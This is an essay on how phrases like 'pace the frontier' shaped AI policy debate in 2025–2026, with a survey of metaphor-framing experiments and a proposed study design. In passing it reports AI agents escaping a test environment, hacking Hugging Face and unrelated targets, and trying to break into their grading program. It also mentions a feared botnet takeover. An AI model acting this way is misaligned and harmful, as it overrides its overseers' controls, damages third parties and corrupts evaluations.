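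Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. In *AI #148*, thezvi, who had hoped for a stronger final text, called it the state's "own version of SB 53". It has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's version dropped this provision, which had tied the danger most directly to a decision about a model. Illinois's SB 315 is the third of these state laws.

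Defining the term by computing power is useful because a company knows how many operations it plans to use before it starts training, whereas it may discover a dangerous ability only by testing the finished model. If a law applied only to dangerous models, regulators would need the test results to decide who had to run the tests. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) includes evaluations for dangerous capabilities among the duties that governments could impose on frontier developers, so a law can address danger through its duties even if its definition doesn't mention it.

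The compute threshold misses small models that are dangerous. DeepSeek reported that its V3 has 37 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses to process each token) and that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. V3 was not a mass-casualty weapon, but methods improve, and a model trained with as little compute could one day be much more dangerous. Biden's order allowed for this in biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The revenue test leaves a different gap, because a start-up with billions from investors and no sales escapes the heavier duties.

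An article in Lawfare warned that the definitions in state and federal AI bills might not fit later models, which were likely to have quite different capabilities. California's lawmakers seem to have expected this, since they told a state department to review the definitions every year.

### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July 2026, appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The employees wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They then asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". The warning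 is in the two short paragraphs before this request rather than in the phrase itself.

The signatories didn't agree on much beyond that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted companies to coordinate to slow it.

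The press made the request sound more urgent. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, a CNN report, wrote that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, but they had asked for the means to slow it later. Gold misstated the request but still conveyed the warning, since she gave the reason in the same sentence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, included the condition that Gold left out, "if it ever becomes necessary".

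In a post quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Altman was less relaxed, saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues tried to specify what the tools would do. They proposed a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, the government would give the company incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would pace one kind of work rather than the whole company. They weren't sure that even this would do more good than harm, so most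 of their advice was about preparation, such as better information for the government and technology for verifying agreements.

### Amodei's change of mind

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, pointed out that in January 2026 Amodei considered it essentially impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on regardless. In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

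Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

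He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This explains reasonably well what people would do with the extra time, but it doesn't establish that a year or two is enough.

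His definition of "pacing the frontier" contains more than a warning. He called it building AI at "a balanced rate" that aims at safety while still achieving the benefits and dealing with "geopolitical dilemmas". That puts risk, opportunity and rivalry in one sentence, and readers could choose the part they liked. In practice he proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have.
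2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei took the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but a datacenter training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, which is probably why Amodei put them first, but he would still have to get them into Chinese companies.

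### Who agreed and who refused

Altman repeated the phrase within hours and added that OpenAI had been discussing the idea for weeks and would accept independent evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). His post named no danger. Musk said Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but he is not confirmed to have used the phrase. Mark Zuckerberg had doubts. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry didn't need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

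President Trump responded to a claim about risk by talking about rivalry. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Late that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He evidently took "pace" to mean "brake", which is roughly what Amodei meant, although the people who coined the phrase had avoided the word "pause".

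The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, didn't read the essay as a warning either. Alberto quotes its claim that Amodei wanted "to curb China's AI development" and preserve an American monopoly. The claim has some basis, since Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay.

Other critics asked who would do the pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but didn't trust a company to restrain itself. He noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because METR doesn't have the threat of government penalties behind it as bank supervisors do.

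In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", Rao (2026) used the phrase "frontier pacing" to promise faster AI development. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

### Six weeks

In his November sequel, Amodei proposed legislation on pacing. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, one of the proposal's five principles, also called "pacing the frontier", would let regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards weren't good enough. This is far more specific than the July request for tools, and it again ties "frontier" to dangerous capabilities, much as Anderljung and colleagues did in 2023.

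Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports another principle, under which a company would have to wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait for itself and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, so the company would make up some of the lost time. Six weeks is much shorter than the year or two Amodei had wanted across the whole industry, but Anthropic still gave something up by delaying.

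Altman and Greg Brockman replied the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI also offered a way to measure the frontier by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A score of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and a steady fall in the score would show steady progress. This only partly answers Lambert, because a model's skill at hacking may not improve at the same rate as its skill at predicting text, and outsiders would need access to check the figures.

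Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported for the conservative National Review that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted to go much further than he did. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought a deal with China. He thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China would allow without such a deal.

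ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes part of this. The article puts China six or seven months behind the US, but says the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models, so a slower American industry would also slow China's. Its author distinguishes pacing from delaying a finished model's release for tests, which doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, and thinks American regulation is heading towards such delays.

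Federal policy up to December fits that description. Trump's voluntary June scheme lets the government examine frontier models before release, and the White House accord provides for auditors but doesn't limit the pace of development. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had announced that it would allow them in some form. Congress had passed nothing, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change after Democrats took control of both chambers in January. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't limit the pace of development either.

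### Dangers, actions and abilities

One explanation is that a phrase keeps its warning if it names a danger or an action, and loses it if it names an ability. This fits "frontier AI" fairly well, since the phrase literally refers to ability and other people left the danger out almost as soon as they began to define it. It fits "superintelligence" badly, since that word also names an ability. Casar could still use it to demand a ban and expect people to know why, because it had been associated with Bostrom's argument for twelve years.

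"Pace the frontier" names an action without giving a reason for it, and people who heard the phrase supplied several: fear of losing control, a company's self-interest, American hostility to China, and even a wish to go faster. Trump's use of the word "hoax" is good evidence that he heard the fear, and the Global Times's reading is evidence that others can miss it entirely. The phrase reliably conveyed the request to slow down, or to be able to.

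The timing also makes the explanation hard to test. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and nearly everyone who used the phrase afterwards knew about the attack, so readers that summer might have taken even a phrase that named only an ability as a warning.

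## What experiments show about metaphors and opinion

People often heard these phrases at about the same time as an alarming story, such as the Hugging Face attack or the blackmail experiment, so documents can't show which of the two affected them. Researchers can isolate the effect of the words in an experiment by randomly assigning which words each person reads. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

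### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. Both versions had the same crime statistics. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those people wanted to hunt the beast and cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading. The students treated crime in much the same way, depending on which metaphor they had read. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms. Only 3% named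 the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, while the majority named the statistics.

Four online experiments then varied how the metaphor appeared. In the last two, people chose what to investigate instead of proposing a solution.

| Experiment | Participants | Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | Throughout, with matching verbs | 74% | 56% |
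| 2 | 253 | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | 235 | In a synonym task before the report | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | 178 | One word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 172 | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

The metaphor had no effect when it came last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor changes how people understand the sentences after it. For example, it could affect whether they take a city's weakened "defense systems" to mean too few police or too little prevention. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei put "country of geniuses" after his list of six properties. If the same holds for AI, the phrase did little to change how people understood the list, although it could still have affected how they read the rest of the essay.

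The metaphors in these experiments affected which remedy people preferred. A beast and a virus are both dangerous, and people didn't need a metaphor to see that 55,000 crimes a year were a problem. The question about AI is slightly different and the effect harder to produce, because "geniuses" would have to make people see a danger that the word doesn't mention.

### The failed replications

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), a second set of experiments, found that the metaphors still mattered when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) repeated this test with some improvements. It added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and versions without the report's other metaphors, such as the weakened defence systems. Two of its four experiments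 also asked people about policy before they read anything.

They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The first three had only about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably. They calculated that they needed at least 967 and ran the fourth with 1,026. They scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average was 1.05 for the beast metaphor, 1.09 for the virus metaphor and 1.10 for the plain word "problem".

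Reading the report seemed to change opinions. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people had read. The comparison is imperfect because the first question was about large American cities and the second about Addison. But it suggests that a few alarming facts about crime had more influence than the choice of metaphor.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied a year later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that Steen and colleagues had put neighbourhood watch programmes in the wrong category. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated these programmes at 59 in the earlier research but at 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted them as reform, and combined data from the fourth experiment with data from a new one of their own. In the combined data, enforcement was the first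 choice of 34.0% of people who had read about a beast and 29.6% of those who had read about a virus.

Whether this small difference is statistically significant depends on the analysis. In a model that controlled for age, sex and politics, the metaphor had a significant effect (p = 0.041). A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.16, which means a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six if the metaphor had no effect.

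Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed policy. When the 521 participants chose between more street patrols and better education, 61.0% of those who read about a beast chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about a virus. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party. In this experiment, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 percentage points, almost three times the gap between the metaphors. The metaphor's effect is probably real, but much smaller than it first seemed.

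### Ninety-one studies of political metaphors

A meta-analysis of metaphors in politics combined the results of 91 studies from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, to compare metaphorical messages with non-metaphorical ones. The average effect was d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of individual answers). This means the average person who read a metaphor was more persuaded than about 54% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if metaphors had no effect.

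The effect was larger when the metaphor shaped more of the message. It was 0.04 for messages that only used metaphorical words and 0.22 for those that organised a whole account around a metaphor, for example by covering an election as a game that somebody is winning. A minister who mentions a country of geniuses once is only using metaphorical words. Amodei's 2026 thought experiment, in which he works out what such a country might do, is closer to an account organised around a metaphor.

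Metaphorical words also affected beliefs (0.27) much more than attitudes such as support for a policy (0.03). If "country of geniuses" works like the average metaphor, it should change what people think AI can do far more than what they want a government to do about it. These figures may be too high, because studies in journals reported larger effects than those published elsewhere, mostly in dissertations and conference papers. That difference could be due to chance, however.

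### Experiments on AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it. Between January and May 2026, they gave American participants seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest products and videos. One version of the language-model text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

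Before and after reading the articles, the 815 people who passed a reading test answered questions about loss of control, jobs, safety testing, responsibility for harm and AI's overall effect on society. Hou and colleagues found that the human terms had little or no effect on these opinions. The articles about catastrophe changed opinions substantially and also led people to describe AI in more human terms.

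This is good evidence that an explicit warning can change opinions in one sitting, and that changing the vocabulary may not. But the fifth group read different articles, so the facts or tone of those articles could have caused the change, as well as the warning. The human terms were also mild. People often say that computers "think", whereas "a country of geniuses" is a much bigger claim about what AI can do. Hou and colleagues point out that human terms might still affect people who read them repeatedly over months or years.

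A positive message can also change opinions about policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. If positive messages about medicine work the same way, a minister who promises that a country of geniuses will cure diseases may be reducing support for regulation, though the promise could do this without the metaphor.

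*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how FrameWorks Institute, an American communications research group, tested several metaphors for AI, including steroids, a rigged game and an amplifier. The test messages explained each metaphor and then stated the harm, for example that "just as steroids have negative side effects, so can AI". The surveys, of 7,867 adults, compared people who read a message with people who read nothing. If a message increased support for regulation, this design couldn't show whether the cause was the metaphor or the sentences around it, such as the statement of harm.

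The group's pilot survey gave each of 250 people one of five plain definitions of AI, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious.

*From tools to thieves* (2025) instead collected over 12,000 metaphors that people chose for AI themselves. People who called it a "god" or a "brain" tended to trust it more, and those who called it a "thief" trusted it less. This is a correlation, so people may pick a metaphor that suits an opinion they already have. But the finding should worry critics who call AI a god to make its builders look vain, since some people seem to mean the word as praise.

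### A test of the phrase

None of these experiments tested "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A workable test would give four groups the same short news item about an AI company, except that each group would read a different description of what the company hopes to build.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | The company expects to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". |
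| Phrase and 2024 definition | The same sentence, then Amodei's six properties in plain words |
| Phrase, definition and 2026 threat | The same text, then a warning that the system could try to take power or help someone to make a biological weapon |
| Plain description | The company expects to build "a very capable AI system", then the six properties |

The most important comparison is between the second and fourth groups, because their texts differ only in the phrase. Comparing the second and third shows what the warning adds, which is why the third group also reads the definition. The phrase should come first, since a metaphor at the end had no effect on people who read about Addison. All four texts should leave out Amodei's name and his dates, or differences between the groups could reflect opinions of him or his forecast. With more money, researchers could add a fifth group that reads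 the definition and the warning without the phrase, to find out whether the phrase makes a warning more persuasive.

The experiment should measure three things.

People would estimate how many workers the system could replace, how fast it could work and how long it could work alone. The meta-analysis suggests that the phrase is most likely to affect these beliefs about capability.

Researchers should measure worry with separate questions about misuse, loss of control, unemployment and another country getting the system first. A single question would combine worry about risk with worry about rivalry, and the word "country" might well increase only the worry about rivalry.

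**Support for policies.** People would rate their support for mandatory safety tests, tighter export controls on chips and faster permits for datacenters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analyses a survey of 1,099 Americans, suggests also measuring support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a more detailed method, in which people compare pairs of proposed rules that differ in their purpose (safety or innovation) and in who writes them (governments or companies).

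Before the main experiment, a separate group should say what a government ought to do if a real country of 50 million geniuses appeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this step with the beast and the virus. Without it, researchers won't know whether the metaphor suggests an alliance, a trade deal, a bigger army or some other policy. The same group should classify each policy as a response to risk, to rivalry or to neither, so that researchers don't argue about the categories afterwards, as happened with neighbourhood watch.

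The smaller the effect researchers want to detect, the more participants they need. The figures below are for a comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false positive.

| Effect to detect | Reason for choosing it | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.20 | The usual definition of "small" | About 400 | About 1,600 |
| d = 0.11 | Average in the meta-analysis | About 1,300 | About 5,200 |
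| d = 0.04 | Average for metaphorical words | About 9,800 | About 39,000 |

The middle row is a sensible target. The researchers could reach it with fewer participants by also asking the policy questions a week earlier and adjusting the results statistically for each person's earlier answers. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, about 660 people per group are enough, or 2,650 in total. Steen and colleagues had to exclude 15% of the participants in their largest experiment, so recruiting about 3,100 would be safer. At the $16.50 an hour that Hou and colleagues budgeted, a six-minute survey of that many people would cost about $5,000 each time, plus the survey company's fees.

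An experiment of this size could miss an effect of 0.04 on support for a policy, so a null result would not prove the phrase has no effect. It would also be weak evidence about ministers and their advisers, who know more about AI than most people and may have heard the phrase dozens of times. Researchers could test the same texts on legislative staff but would struggle to recruit 2,650 of them.
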